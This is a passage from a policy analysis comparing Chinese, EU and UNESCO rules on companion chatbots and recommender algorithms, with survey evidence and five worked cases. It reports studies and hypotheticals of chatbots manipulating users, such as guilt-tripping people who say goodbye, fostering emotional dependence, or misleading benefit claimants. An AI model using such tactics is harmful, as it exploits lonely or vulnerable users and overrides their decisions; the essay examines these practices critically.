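The rules for minors are stricter. Companies may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or family member. China's September 2026 draft on minors would repeat this ban in a higher-ranking regulation. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. Companies must also provide a restricted mode with time limits, and let parents see summaries of a child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

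### Political content in the same rules

The law firm Han Kun describes the measures as the first Chinese rules to treat inducement by human-like AI as the core risk. But Article 8 also forbids a long list of content, including subversion, separatism, "historical nihilism" (an official term for accounts of the past that undermine the Communist Party's version), illegal religious activity, rumours and violations of socialist core values. After the draft, the regulator narrowed the range of services covered but lengthened the list of forbidden content, adding subversion and historical nihilism.

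These duties apply whether or not the user depends on the chatbot. If a laid-off worker complains about the government to his companion chatbot and it agrees with him, the company might face a charge under the content rules even if he uses it for only five minutes a week. The company complies if the chatbot changes the subject every time, though he may then find it hard to confide in. Training data must also comply with socialist core values, so the social-order account influences how the chatbot behaves before anyone uses it.

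Companies must file a safety assessment with the provincial regulator before launching a companion service. They must file again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or if it poses risks to national security. The assessment covers how long people use the service, their ages, and how the company identifies and helps users in extreme situations. Officials could probably learn more about dependence from it than from the general filing for a recommendation algorithm.

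The fines are small, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan, about 30,000 US dollars. A company that refuses to correct a breach, or commits a serious one, may have to stop the service and pay 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum applies if a company endangers users' lives and health and harm results.

### How Chinese platforms responded

Large companies nevertheless withdrew products before the measures took effect. Tencent removed user-created characters from its Yuanbao assistant on 30 June. ByteDance announced on 3 July that it would close a similar feature of Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, on 15 July. Alibaba told users of its Qwen assistant on 4 July that it would remove human-like characters on 10 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*).

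*Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that the companies closed characters for role-playing, language learning and writing scenes. They kept the agents that shop or make bookings for people. A character that only teaches French would probably count as education, which the measures exclude, so the companies seem to have removed more than they had to. Xue argues that firms preferred to stop altogether because compliance is expensive and the boundary is uncertain. ByteDance cited a product adjustment. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Dingding, an internet commentator, who thought weak commercial prospects had also played a part.

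ByteDance stayed in the market, however. Its notice directed Doubao's users to a separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). Someone who used to chat with a character inside a general assistant may now do so in an app only for companionship. The separation helps regulators see which service needs supervision, but it isn't obviously better for the user.

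The closures may also have hurt the people the measures are supposed to protect. Some users objected on Weibo that they were losing long-term companions. Doubao's users had 12 days' notice and could export their conversations until 15 October, but Qwen's users had only six days before their human-like characters disappeared. The measures require advance notice when a service ends, but a week is very short for someone who is dependent. A gradual end with an offer of human support would be kinder.

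### The EU's proposal for minors

Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act proposal would cover AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Their providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Because the duties are the same for both types of service, a provider couldn't avoid them by calling a general assistant a homework tool. The uncertainty over scope that troubled Chinese companies therefore matters less in the EU's proposal, although Roeingh finds the definitions hard to apply.

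| | China's Interim Measures | Article 14 of the KIDS Act proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Under negotiation |
| Who is protected | All users, with extra rules for minors and the elderly | Minors |
| Main rule on dependence | Companies may not induce it | Companies must avoid simulated relationships likely to create it |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Banned | Allowed unless dependence is likely |
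| Memory of earlier conversations | Allowed, but users can delete the record | Off by default, except where safety requires it |
| Access for young children | Guardian's consent under 14 | Parental tools under 13 |
| Before launch | Safety assessment, which the company files with the regulator | Risk assessment |

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The proposal is more permissive than her statement. Roeingh stresses that it targets the design choices that turn companionship into dependence, not companionship itself. A chatbot could comfort a boy whose dog has died, but it probably could not tell him every night that it had missed him and that nobody else understood him.

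Each of those messages might look harmless to a moderator who read it on its own. Roeingh argues that the harm may come from the pattern over weeks or months, so a provider can't find it by checking individual answers for forbidden content. The provider would need to test long conversations and perhaps follow real users. The proposal requires monitoring after launch but exempts micro and small enterprises. This exemption is strange if dependence takes months to appear, because a company with ten employees can run a very absorbing companion chatbot.

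The limit on memory is the most specific of the design rules. A companion that recalls yesterday's quarrel seems to know the child, which makes the relationship feel continuous. The proposal allows memory for safety because a chatbot with no record that a child mentioned suicide yesterday could miss the danger today. The company would have to keep sensitive information for emergencies without using it to make the companion more endearing. Roeingh also points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training, even though training can make a chatbot warm and agreeable without anyone programming it to act as a friend.

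The proposal would prohibit chatbots inside social networks, video platforms or games from starting automatically or appearing prominently, and would prohibit platforms from encouraging minors to use them. Children under 13 could access chatbots only through parental tools, but generally could not have social media accounts. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, asks what evidence supports this difference. An expert report for the Commission had recommended that under-13s not use either kind of service unsupervised, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026).

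Adults would get much less protection in the EU. It has no rules specific to AI companions, so adults depend mainly on the AI Act's ban on manipulation and on general data protection and platform law. The European consumer group BEUC calls the AI Act's safeguards "feeble" in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026). The proposed Digital Fairness Act would add an off switch for certain AI features that keep people interacting. If a companion gradually persuades a man to spend every evening with it and give up his friends, a Chinese official can rely on a ban that explicitly mentions dependence. A European authority would have to identify a manipulative technique and a changed decision, and show that losing his friends was serious enough.

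### Does the evidence favour a time limit?

Galissaire reports a June 2026 YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents, carried out for interface, a European think tank. Among users of AI companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% of general chatbot users. Half of the regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all children surveyed.

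The 14-percentage-point gap between companions and general chatbots is consistent with design having an effect, but the children who choose companions may differ from those who choose general chatbots. Unhappy teenagers may also turn to companions for comfort. As Galissaire says, wanting to spend less time on something is not a diagnosis of addiction, but it is close to a test for loss of control, which China's rules on addictive algorithms lack.

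Chinese figures are more alarming but harder to interpret. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% agreed that they wanted to talk only to AI. A child could agree with that after a bad day at school, so the figure doesn't show how many had withdrawn from their friends.

In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and co-authors at MIT and OpenAI published a four-week randomised trial in which 981 adults used different versions of ChatGPT by text or voice. Participants who chose to use it more tended to finish the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less, whichever version they had. The researchers randomly assigned the versions and conversation topics but not the amount of use, so the trial doesn't show that using ChatGPT more caused the loneliness.

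The study casts doubt on a two-hour threshold. Participants used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, so a two-hour reminder would hardly ever have appeared, yet differences between lighter and heavier users were already visible. The threshold also counts only continuous use, so a student who uses a companion chatbot for twenty minutes after every lesson would never see the reminder.

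Rules about particular designs have better evidence behind them. Xin Yanyan, of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, mentions foreign research in which chatbots made users feel guilty when they tried to leave. In 2025, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and co-authors examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot appealed to guilt, hinted that the user would miss something or used a similar tactic. The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and curiosity and anger explained this better than enjoyment did.

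The experiments show that one identifiable feature keeps people talking after they have decided to stop, for reasons other than pleasure. This directly supports a rule like China's Article 19, and supports the EU's approach more generally. But a few more messages after a goodbye are not dependence, and the experiments did not follow people for months. A two-hour reminder may do some good as an easy precaution, but neither study provides a reason for choosing two hours.

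### The objection that the rules are paternalistic

Writing about the American debate, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that protection "should start with parents". It says parental controls accommodate differences between families better than bans or sweeping restrictions. In the YouGov survey, 89% of teenagers familiar with generative AI named at least one benefit. OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* also asks policymakers to recognise positive uses and promote parental controls, though it accepts the need for safeguards against manipulative outputs.

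Parents often don't know enough to do this job alone. They can set time limits, but they can't easily find out that a companion chatbot acts upset whenever their child logs off. In the same survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% confided in it. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support in guiding their children's use. Galissaire concludes that the main responsibility should stay with the companies that design the systems.

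The objection is stronger against some provisions than others. A ban on guilt-tripping users who want to leave takes nothing from people who benefit from a companion, and it respects the user's decision to leave. China's ban on virtual relatives for minors may deprive a lonely 17-year-old of real comfort from a virtual older brother, and it also covers teenagers who have plenty of friends and use the app twice a week. The EU's test would allow the virtual brother if dependence was unlikely, but the company that profits from the user's attachment would be the first to judge that. A simple ban avoids this problem.

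For adults, the duty to call an emergency contact is the most intrusive part of the Chinese measures. There is a good case for it when someone is about to kill themselves, because the harm is irreversible and many suicidal crises pass. But Latham & Watkins also list "major property loss" as a situation that requires a call. If a man tells his companion chatbot that he is putting his savings into a friend's restaurant, the company might call his sister. His plan may be foolish, but he is entitled to make it. People who expect such calls will also confide less, including about suicide.

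Better targeting would answer part of the objection. The legal scholars 董慧娟 and 汪彬 (2026) criticise the measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and propose adding users' mental state. That would protect a depressed 40-year-old, whom special rules for minors and the elderly miss, and could spare a 70-year-old in good mental health some unnecessary warnings. But the company would have to judge people's mental health from their private conversations, and many users would object to that more than to a pop-up warning.

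## UNESCO's guidance on manipulation

UNESCO's member states asked for guidelines on companion chatbots in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Their request is in paragraph 125 of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). China's rules on such chatbots took effect in July 2026, and the EU's are still a proposal.

Paragraph 125 also contains the Recommendation's only use of the word "manipulate". It calls for "special attention" to the possibility of using AI "to manipulate and abuse human cognitive biases". The sentence doesn't define manipulation, leaving open whether it requires intent, a changed decision or harm. It also doesn't ban manipulation or specify who must pay this attention. Paragraph 26 comes closer to a ban when it rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

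### Autonomy, welfare and social harmony

Other paragraphs deal with influence on people without using the word, and most of them fit one of the three accounts of harm.

| Concern | Paragraph | What UNESCO's member states agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 44 | Education should help people make informed decisions about using AI and protect them from "undue influence" |
| Autonomy | 51 | States, companies and civil society should study how AI recommendations affect people's "decision-making autonomy" |
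| Autonomy | 127 | Users should be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, refuse, and ask for a human |
| Welfare | 124 | States should set up research on harms to mental health, such as depression, isolation and addiction, and on how to regulate them |
| Welfare | 125 | Guidelines on robots and chatbots should pay special attention to mental and physical health |
| Welfare | 129 | States should encourage research on long-term use of AI, especially by children |
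| Social harmony | 22–24 | AI should support peaceful societies and not turn groups against each other |
| Social harmony | 66 | Training data should not foster prejudice or the spread of disinformation |

Human dignity underlies all three groups. Under paragraph 14, AI should not harm or subordinate anyone, "mentally" or otherwise, and it should improve people's quality of life. Individuals "or groups" decide what quality of life means, as long as they respect human rights. Letting individuals decide protects a nurse who enjoys four hours of cooking videos from an official who thinks she should be reading. But a government may claim to speak for a group, which could weaken that protection.

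The passages on autonomy rely heavily on people knowing about the technology they are using. Compliance with paragraph 127 is the easiest to check, but people who use companion apps generally know they are talking to software and may become attached to it anyway. Paragraph 128 asks states to raise awareness of technologies that mimic human emotions, which has the same weakness. The right to refuse a machine and ask for a human is more useful, for instance to someone whose benefits office has replaced its telephone line with a chatbot.

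On welfare, UNESCO mostly asks for research. In paragraph 129, it calls for studies that use several methods to examine long-term use. This is sensible because a four-week trial can't show how years of using a companion chatbot affect a child. Paragraph 122 goes further by asking states to regulate AI for mental health so that it is safe and "scientifically and medically proven". That would cover a chatbot sold as therapy, but might not cover companion chatbots that are sold as friends.

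UNESCO's guidance covers recommender systems in several paragraphs. Under paragraph 113, states should ensure that users have access to diverse viewpoints and learn why a platform removed their content. Under paragraph 114, media education should cover the good and bad effects of recommender systems. Paragraph 98, however, calls for states to ensure that algorithmic recommendation gives "local content" more visibility. This would steer users for a cultural purpose, and the paragraph doesn't require platforms to tell them. Regulators might interpret "local content" differently, for example as French songs in France or patriotic dramas in China.

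### Two readings of paragraph 24

All 193 states that then belonged to UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. They included China and every EU member, but not the United States. By adopting it, they endorsed paragraph 24, under which AI should not "undermine freedom and autonomous decision-making" or the safety of people and communities. It also should not "divide and turn individuals and groups against each other".

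Suppose a factory closes, and videos in which laid-off workers blame the owners spread through a video app. A Chinese official could cite paragraph 24 to argue that the feed is turning workers against employers, and tell the company to show fewer of these videos. A European official could cite the same paragraph to argue that secretly burying them would undermine viewers' freedom to make up their own minds.

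The wording allows both readings because it lists individual freedom and communal peace together without ranking them. It also gives no test for when a feed has divided people, so "divide" could mean using bots to fabricate a quarrel or just letting people see a real one.

Existing laws differ in the same way. China requires platforms to spread "positive energy", which favours calm, while the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to consider both free expression and civic discourse.

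The European reading is better supported, although no court or committee has the power to impose it. Paragraph 22 ties peaceful societies to human rights, and paragraph 11 allows limits on those rights only if they are lawful, reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Paragraph 140 says to read the Recommendation as a whole, so a general duty to keep a feed positive is hard to defend. A Chinese official might cite paragraph 65, which asks states to take full account of cultural and social diversity, but the same sentence gives human rights precedence.

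### The 2023 platform guidelines

UNESCO published its Guidelines for the Governance of Digital Platforms in 2023, after a consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments. The guidelines centre on freedom of expression and access to information, and call for more transparent platforms, better risk assessment and independent regulators. They also treat governments as a possible source of illegitimate influence, because a state influences people when it decides what they may see.

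*The final text of UNESCO's Guidelines*, from the digital-rights organisation Global Partners Digital, explains that states may restrict expression only under Articles 19(3) and 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on the subject. Under Article 19(3), a restriction must have a basis in law and be necessary for one of a few aims, including national security and public order. Article 20 covers war propaganda and incitement to hatred. Social order is therefore a legitimate aim under the guidelines, but the government has to show that a restriction is necessary. Requiring a trending list to favour stories about rescue teams over celebrity divorces would be unlikely to meet that test. China signed the covenant in 1998 but had not ratified it when the guidelines appeared.

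The guidelines also ask states not to make platforms monitor everything their users post. The Digital Services Act already rules out such a duty. Article 9 of China's provisions requires companies to recognise unlawful material and stop it from spreading, which is difficult without general monitoring.

The guidelines' treatment of recommender systems moved towards the autonomy account during drafting. ARTICLE 19's *UNESCO digital platform regulation guidelines risks free speech* criticised the second draft but welcomed its greater attention to these systems and its provision for giving users more control over what platforms recommend. The free-expression group also thought this draft put more weight on human rights.

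The guidelines carry less authority than the Recommendation because the General Conference didn't adopt them as a recommendation. The Chinese edition has a disclaimer that its views are the authors' and not necessarily UNESCO's. A critic of Chinese policy can point out that Beijing endorsed paragraph 24, but not that it endorsed the guidelines.

### Influence through brain data

Neurotechnology measures or alters nervous system activity, for example through a headset that detects how attentive its wearer is. UNESCO's member states adopted a separate Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in Samarkand in November 2025, and it entered into force on 12 November, according to Smedley (2025).

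UNESCO's neurotechnology Recommendation is considerably more specific about manipulation than the 2021 text. In it, UNESCO asks states to prohibit using neural data in recommender systems for manipulative purposes, restrict nudging, and ban marketing to people while they sleep, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. The Recommendation also addresses products that influence behaviour or foster dependency, according to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*.

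A feed normally can't detect that a person is bored until she does something, such as scroll past a clip. A headset might detect the drop in her attention before she acts, and a game could change the scene before she noticed that she wanted to stop. A system that always prevented boredom would take away a chance to decide to stop. She might enjoy the game and lose no money, so this is mainly a problem of autonomy.

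An earlier draft, from May 2025, had a much broader rule. According to The Sociable, it said neurotechnology should "never be used to exert undue influence or manipulation". Officials would have to decide what counts as undue before applying that rule. The ban on marketing during sleep is easier to apply, because a sleeping person can't consider an offer.

### What governments and developers have to check

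According to UNESCO, member states negotiate a Recommendation word by word and then apply it voluntarily. UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes such texts as non-binding guidance that can form the basis of national policies. A treaty such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI binds the states that ratify it, but no state faces a sanction for ignoring a Recommendation. UNESCO instead offers two questionnaires, one about countries and one about individual AI systems.

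UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) is a tool for assessing countries. An independent consultant or research organisation completes the assessment with a national team from government, universities, business and civil society. The resulting report covers the country's laws, skills and infrastructure, and UNESCO uses it to plan its help. UNESCO says the aim is not to rank countries.

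In question 2.2.7.2, UNESCO asks whether the country has a law or policy on how AI affects social media, with transparency, false information and hate speech as example topics. China and France could both answer yes, citing China's 2022 provisions and the EU's Digital Services Act respectively. A follow-up question covers whether anyone has assessed how well the law works, but not whether the law protects users from the government.

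The second questionnaire, UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), is mainly for officials who buy AI systems, though developers can use it too. Its questions mention manipulation only in the sense of an attacker tampering with the system. The closest question about influence on people is 9.2.7, on whether people might rely on AI so heavily that their autonomy suffers.

Suppose a city wants to buy a chatbot that advises unemployed people on which jobs to apply for. To answer the question properly, the official needs to find out whether users compare the chatbot's suggestions with other vacancies or simply follow them. If there is a risk, she records how serious and how likely it is, whom it affects and for how long, and whether the harm can be undone. She then describes the safeguards and the circumstances in which the city would switch the chatbot off.

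The scale for seriousness has four levels. A harm is "serious" if it temporarily degrades someone's autonomy and "critical" if the damage is significant and lasting. The official can apply either level without finding that a job seeker lost money or became ill. The scale therefore follows the autonomy account more closely than the EU's ban on manipulative AI does, since the ban requires significant harm. But the same levels also cover damage to psychological integrity, communal life and democratic society, so the scale draws on all three accounts.

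The question covers over-reliance, which is different from manipulation. A job seeker may trust an honest chatbot too much, while another may distrust a chatbot but still give in when it makes him feel guilty for logging off. The official could record manipulation in the open-ended part of the form, but only if she thought of it. It would be better to ask whether the system uses people's moods or weaknesses to change what they do, and how the supplier has tested for this.

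She may also lack the information to answer. UNESCO acknowledges that buyers often know too little about a system's design and suggests sending questions to the bidders, who have an interest in reassuring her. It encourages governments to publish completed assessments, which would at least let outsiders challenge the answers.

### Is broad wording any use?

The Recommendation is easy to criticize. If Chinese and European officials can cite the same sentence to support opposite decisions about the factory videos, the sentence doesn't determine which decision is right. It may even do harm by letting a government present its existing policy as compliance with a global standard. The Recommendation also didn't prompt the main Chinese and European rules, since China's draft provisions and the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act were both public before UNESCO's members adopted it.

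Defenders of the guidance can reply that it gives countries without such rules a starting point. Paragraph 69 describes norms that "can mature into best practices, laws and regulations". UNESCO's *Ethics of neurotechnology*, a press release from November 2025, says the organisation is helping more than 80 countries put its AI principles into national law. Those countries have not necessarily passed such laws, but many governments are working from the same list of concerns. Critics can also use the shared vocabulary to ask a government how a policy fits a text it approved.

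Chile has used the readiness assessment. UNESCO's *Chile* (2023) combines the completed questionnaire, which covers the country's laws, institutions and skills, with concerns and priorities from a national consultation. In May 2024 the Chilean government sent Congress an AI bill that sorted systems by risk and listed subliminal manipulation among prohibited uses. Both features resemble the EU's AI Act much more than paragraph 125. UNESCO's process probably helped Chile decide what a law should cover, but the drafters had to find a definition of manipulation elsewhere.

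## The same cases under each set of rules

A government that looks abroad for a definition of manipulation, as Chile's drafters had to, also imports an idea of what is wrong with it. The differences are easiest to see when the facts stay the same. Suppose one company runs a video app and a companion chatbot in both China and the EU, and the app has more than 45 million EU users. Everyone in these five cases is an adult:

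1. A woman watches the app's short-drama feed for four hours on her day off and enjoys it.
2. A film studio secretly pays the app for third place on its trending list.
3. The app fills its front page with news that the government favours.
4. The app works out that a man is trying to stop gambling and hides gambling content from him without telling him.
5. The chatbot pleads with a lonely man who has asked to log off.

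In the table, Chinese articles are from the 2022 provisions unless it names another text.

| Case | China | EU | UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of enjoyable drama | Unclear: Article 8 bans inducing addiction but has no test for it | No distorted decision, but the app must assess its effects on well-being (Digital Services Act, Article 34) | No objection: people judge their own quality of life (paragraph 14) |
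| Secret payment for a trending place | Forbidden (Article 14) | Forbidden without a label (Digital Services Act, Article 26) | No rule on payment; paragraph 24, on autonomous decisions, is the closest |
| Front page of officially favoured news | Required (Article 11) | Allowed if the app discloses how it ranks and deals with risks to public debate (Digital Services Act, Articles 27, 34 and 35) | Conflicts with paragraph 113 if other viewpoints disappear |
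| Covertly hidden gambling content | Required if the gambling is illegal (Article 9) | Outside the ban on manipulative AI, for lack of significant harm (AI Act, Article 5(1)(a)) | Doubtful, because it undermines autonomous decisions (paragraph 24) |
| Chatbot that pleads | Forbidden (Interim Measures on chatbots, Article 19) | Unclear: the AI Act requires significant harm, and consumer law a distorted decision | No rule: paragraph 125 only asks for guidelines |

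Only the secret payment clearly breaks a binding rule in both China and the EU.

### Where the results are surprising

The EU's ban on manipulative AI does not always protect autonomy. In the gambling case, it allows the app to make a decision for the man without telling him. The Future of Privacy Forum reports a similar example from the Commission's guidelines, in which a music service detects its users' moods, recommends songs to match and limits how much depressing music they hear. This is acceptable because it causes no significant harm.

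EU data protection law may be a bigger obstacle for the app. An inference that someone has a gambling problem is arguably health data, which a company normally can't use without explicit consent. Asking the man for consent would also end the secrecy.

Gambling is illegal in mainland China apart from two state-run lotteries, so the app has to remove promotions for illegal gambling from everyone's feed, regardless of his recovery. But if it hides lawful lottery advertisements from him, it is "shielding" information, which Article 14 forbids in DigiChina's translation. If the narrow reading of that article is right, hiding them doesn't violate it, because one man's lottery habit is not a matter of public opinion.

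The two sets of rules differ most on the front page, where EU law allows but does not require what Chinese law requires. A private company in the EU may favour the government's news, but it has to disclose its main ranking criteria, and an app of this size also has to consider media pluralism and civic discourse. If a ministry paid for the space, the app would have to label it, because Article 26 also covers paid messages with non-commercial aims. Article 26 would not apply if the app gave the ministry the space for free as a favour.

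EU law also steers what people watch by requiring some companies to promote certain content. Under the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, on-demand services such as Netflix must fill at least 30% of their catalogues with European works and give those works prominence. Unlike Article 11, the directive bases its quota on where a programme comes from, so a Belgian comedy that ridicules the Belgian government counts towards it.

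In the chatbot case, China protects an adult's decision more directly than the EU does. Under Article 19, in City-Yuwa's translation, the company may not keep the man talking once he asks to leave, so an official needs only the request and the reply. It doesn't matter whether the man was lonely, whether the chatbot lied or whether he lost anything by staying. (There is still room for argument about what counts as a request. "Goodbye" presumably does, but "I should probably get some sleep" might not.)

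Article 10 also prohibits companies from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. This rule is harder to apply because an official would need evidence of the company's aims, such as an internal memo setting a target for how many users the chatbot persuades to stay after they say goodbye.

A European authority has no comparable shortcut. Roeingh points out that the AI Act was not designed for people's relationships with chatbots. Consumer law offers a better route. If a trader exploits a misfortune grave enough to impair someone's judgement, the law already treats this as a sign of aggressive selling. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposed Digital Fairness Act borrows that wording for its general test of vulnerability. The authority would still have to argue that loneliness is grave enough. The proposal's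 ban on repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision would fit better, but it might allow the chatbot one attempt.

The woman who watches short dramas seems to be the easiest case, since she is doing what she wants. ITIF says the Commission "conflates addiction with attention and engagement", and a careless rule would treat her as an addict. China's Article 8 gives an official no reason to exclude her. The Digital Services Act avoids this problem because her enjoyment hardly matters under it. The company's duty concerns the feed's effects on all its users, so the company may be in breach because of what the same design does to somebody else.

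### Changing one fact at a time

Changing one fact in a case and seeing whether the verdict changes is a better way to identify which interest a rule protects than looking at the verdict alone, because several interests may support the same verdict.

| Changed fact | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The woman had meant to stop after 20 minutes | Article 8 fits better but still has no test | Consumer law may apply if the design impaired her decision to stop |
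| The app labels the studio's place as paid | May still be forbidden | Lawful |
| The front page favours news that is critical of the government | The app fails in its duty under Article 11 | No change |
| The man asked the app to hide gambling content | No change for illegal gambling | Most of the remaining doubts disappear |
| The lonely man stays up talking every night and loses his job | Still forbidden, and the harm supports a further charge of emotional manipulation | The AI Act's ban may now apply |

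In the EU, whether influence is legal usually depends on information, consent or harm. The studio's payment is lawful if it is labelled, and an unpleasant chatbot may become illegal if it causes someone to lose a job. On paper, the political slant of the front page does not change the company's duties, though a regulator might in practice worry more about some slants than others.

Under China's rules, the front-page case depends on the slant. Consent matters much less when the content is illegal, since the man can't ask to have the gambling promotions back. But the chatbot rule, Article 19, protects his wish to leave regardless of his reasons or the topic of conversation, which shows that the rules aren't only meant to maintain order.

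### Order, autonomy and dignity

Broad labels are useful for describing whole systems of regulation but less reliable as a guide to particular rules on influence. Scholars commonly describe China as protecting order, the EU autonomy and UNESCO dignity, or something close to this. For example, legal scholar Anu Bradford's 2023 book *Digital Empires* calls China's model of digital regulation state-driven and the EU's rights-driven.

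Much of what Chinese regulators do concerns people's welfare and has little to do with public opinion. Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) describes a campaign against discriminatory allocation of orders, unfair pricing and excessive penalties for late deliveries. In January 2026 the regulator issued a trial "negative list" of bad practices for businesses such as food delivery, ride-hailing and online travel. A courier who no longer loses half a day's pay for missing an algorithm's impossible deadline gains money and perhaps safety. Article 20 of the 2022 provisions also protects workers' pay and rest, and Article 21 bars companies from using customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.

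The EU's rules are just as mixed. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the "underlying goal" of the AI Act's bans as keeping people able to make autonomous decisions, but the bans apply only if significant harm is at least reasonably likely. In its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act, the European Commission says that unfair digital practices put consumers' economic interests and "mental and physical wellbeing" at risk. The consumer commissioner, Michael McGrath, presented the same proposal as a way to give people "more choice and control", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Albert and colleagues, who wanted a more ambitious law, also object to manipulative design on grounds of both autonomy and well-being.

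EU law also addresses social order, most obviously through the duty to assess effects on elections and civic discourse. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the AI Act's ban on manipulation could also cover unlabelled deepfakes on matters of public interest. These would still have to meet the ban's other conditions, including significant harm, so it protects public debate less than it first appears to.

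UNESCO's Recommendation is founded on dignity, but dignity doesn't decide any of the five cases. The man whose app hides gambling content could say that the app insults his dignity by treating him like a child, and its designers could reply that compulsive gambling was the greater indignity. Paragraph 24, on autonomous decisions, helps him more than paragraph 14 does.

All three sets of rules therefore contain all three concerns. They differ more in which concern takes priority when they conflict. Article 17 of the Chinese provisions protects a user's choice by letting her switch off personalised recommendations. But the favoured news stays on the front page, because Article 11 applies to the page and not to her profile, so official values take priority over her choice there. The AI Act puts welfare ahead of autonomy, since it lets the app secretly hide gambling content as long as nobody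 is seriously hurt. The simple reading is thus roughly right about what has priority in China's rules on public information, but wrong about the EU's best-known ban on manipulation.

In Chinese scholarship on chatbots, Xin Yanyan disagrees with part of this. She compares the December 2025 draft of China's chatbot measures with laws in New York and California. She says the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide how close to get to it and bear the consequences, and intervene only against extreme dangers such as suicide. China, in her account, accepts that users are vulnerable and designs its rules around real social relationships and shared values. On that view, the chatbot rule protects the man's ties to other people rather than his freedom to choose.

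She is right about much of the text. The final measures bar companies from damaging users' real relationships and from aiming to replace social contact, and neither rule makes sense if only choice matters. But her account fits Article 19 poorly. The company has to let the man log off even if he does so to sit alone. If the aim were only to send people back to their families, the article could have protected only users who had someone to go back to.

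Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* compares China with the United States instead. It argues that China regulates emotional dependence itself, at every age, while American laws concentrate on children, suicide and disclosure. It recommends that the United States adopt the broader aim without copying China's approach as a whole. This treats the rule on dependence as separable from the political rules around it, which seems fair in the case of Article 19, because a country could adopt that article without adopting any language about socialist values.

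The claim that dependence is the core target is less well supported. Just Security itself notes that companies must assess eight areas of safety, and that emotional dependence is not one of them. The assessment covers it only indirectly, for instance through data on how long people use the service. A regulator mainly worried about dependence would probably require companies to assess it explicitly.

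Neither comparison includes the EU, and the American contrast can mislead if applied to Europe. Like China, the EU treats dependence as a danger in itself in its proposals on minors and chatbots, so its position on this subject is closer to China's than to California's.

### When the state is the manipulator

The 2022 Chinese provisions apply to anyone who uses recommendation algorithms to provide online information services on the mainland. They have no exception for state-owned companies, so a state newspaper that faked likes on its own app would breach Article 14. But suppose an official phones the company that runs a private app and asks it to put a flood-rescue story at the top. He doesn't provide the service, and the company can say it is carrying out Article 11, so neither has broken the provisions, even if readers think the story reached the top by itself.

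The provisions' one notable restraint on inspectors is Article 29, which requires those who assess algorithms to keep personal information and trade secrets confidential. Under Article 30, anyone may report a violation, but the report goes to the internet regulator or another responsible department, even if the user suspects that the regulator arranged the ranking.

The AI Act goes further, because its definitions of provider and deployer include public authorities. Suppose a benefits office uses a chatbot that misleads poor claimants into dropping valid claims. The office could breach the ban on exploiting people's economic situation, since losing several months' support is a significant harm. However, each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined, and a body that can't be fined has less to fear from breaking the ban, even though the ban still applies to it. The EU's own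 institutions can be fined up to 1.5 million euros for a forbidden practice.

The larger gap is the exemption for systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence agency that used AI to spread panic among a protest movement's supporters might claim it. The claim could be wrong, but a court would have to rule on it before considering whether the system was manipulative. The Digital Services Act wouldn't fill the gap, because it would require the platform to deal with a government's bots but impose no duties on the government.

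EU consumer law covers public bodies when they behave like businesses. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that a German public health insurance fund counted as a trader, in a case about misleading statements to members who were thinking of leaving. A fund that uses a chatbot to plead with departing members could face the same rules as a private company. Those rules would not cover a ministry that steers citizens towards a political opinion, because it isn't selling anything.

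UNESCO's Recommendation has the widest reach here. It addresses governments as both regulators and users of AI, and makes no exception for a ministry that runs its own recommender system. The 2023 platform guidelines identify states more explicitly as a source of improper influence. But for the most part, only the governments in question can act on either document.

### What an authority has to prove

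In the chatbot case, a Chinese inspector can prove a breach with one transcript. A European authority using the AI Act would also have to establish every condition of the Act's ban, including likely significant harm. Under consumer law, it would only have to show the likely effect on the user's decision.

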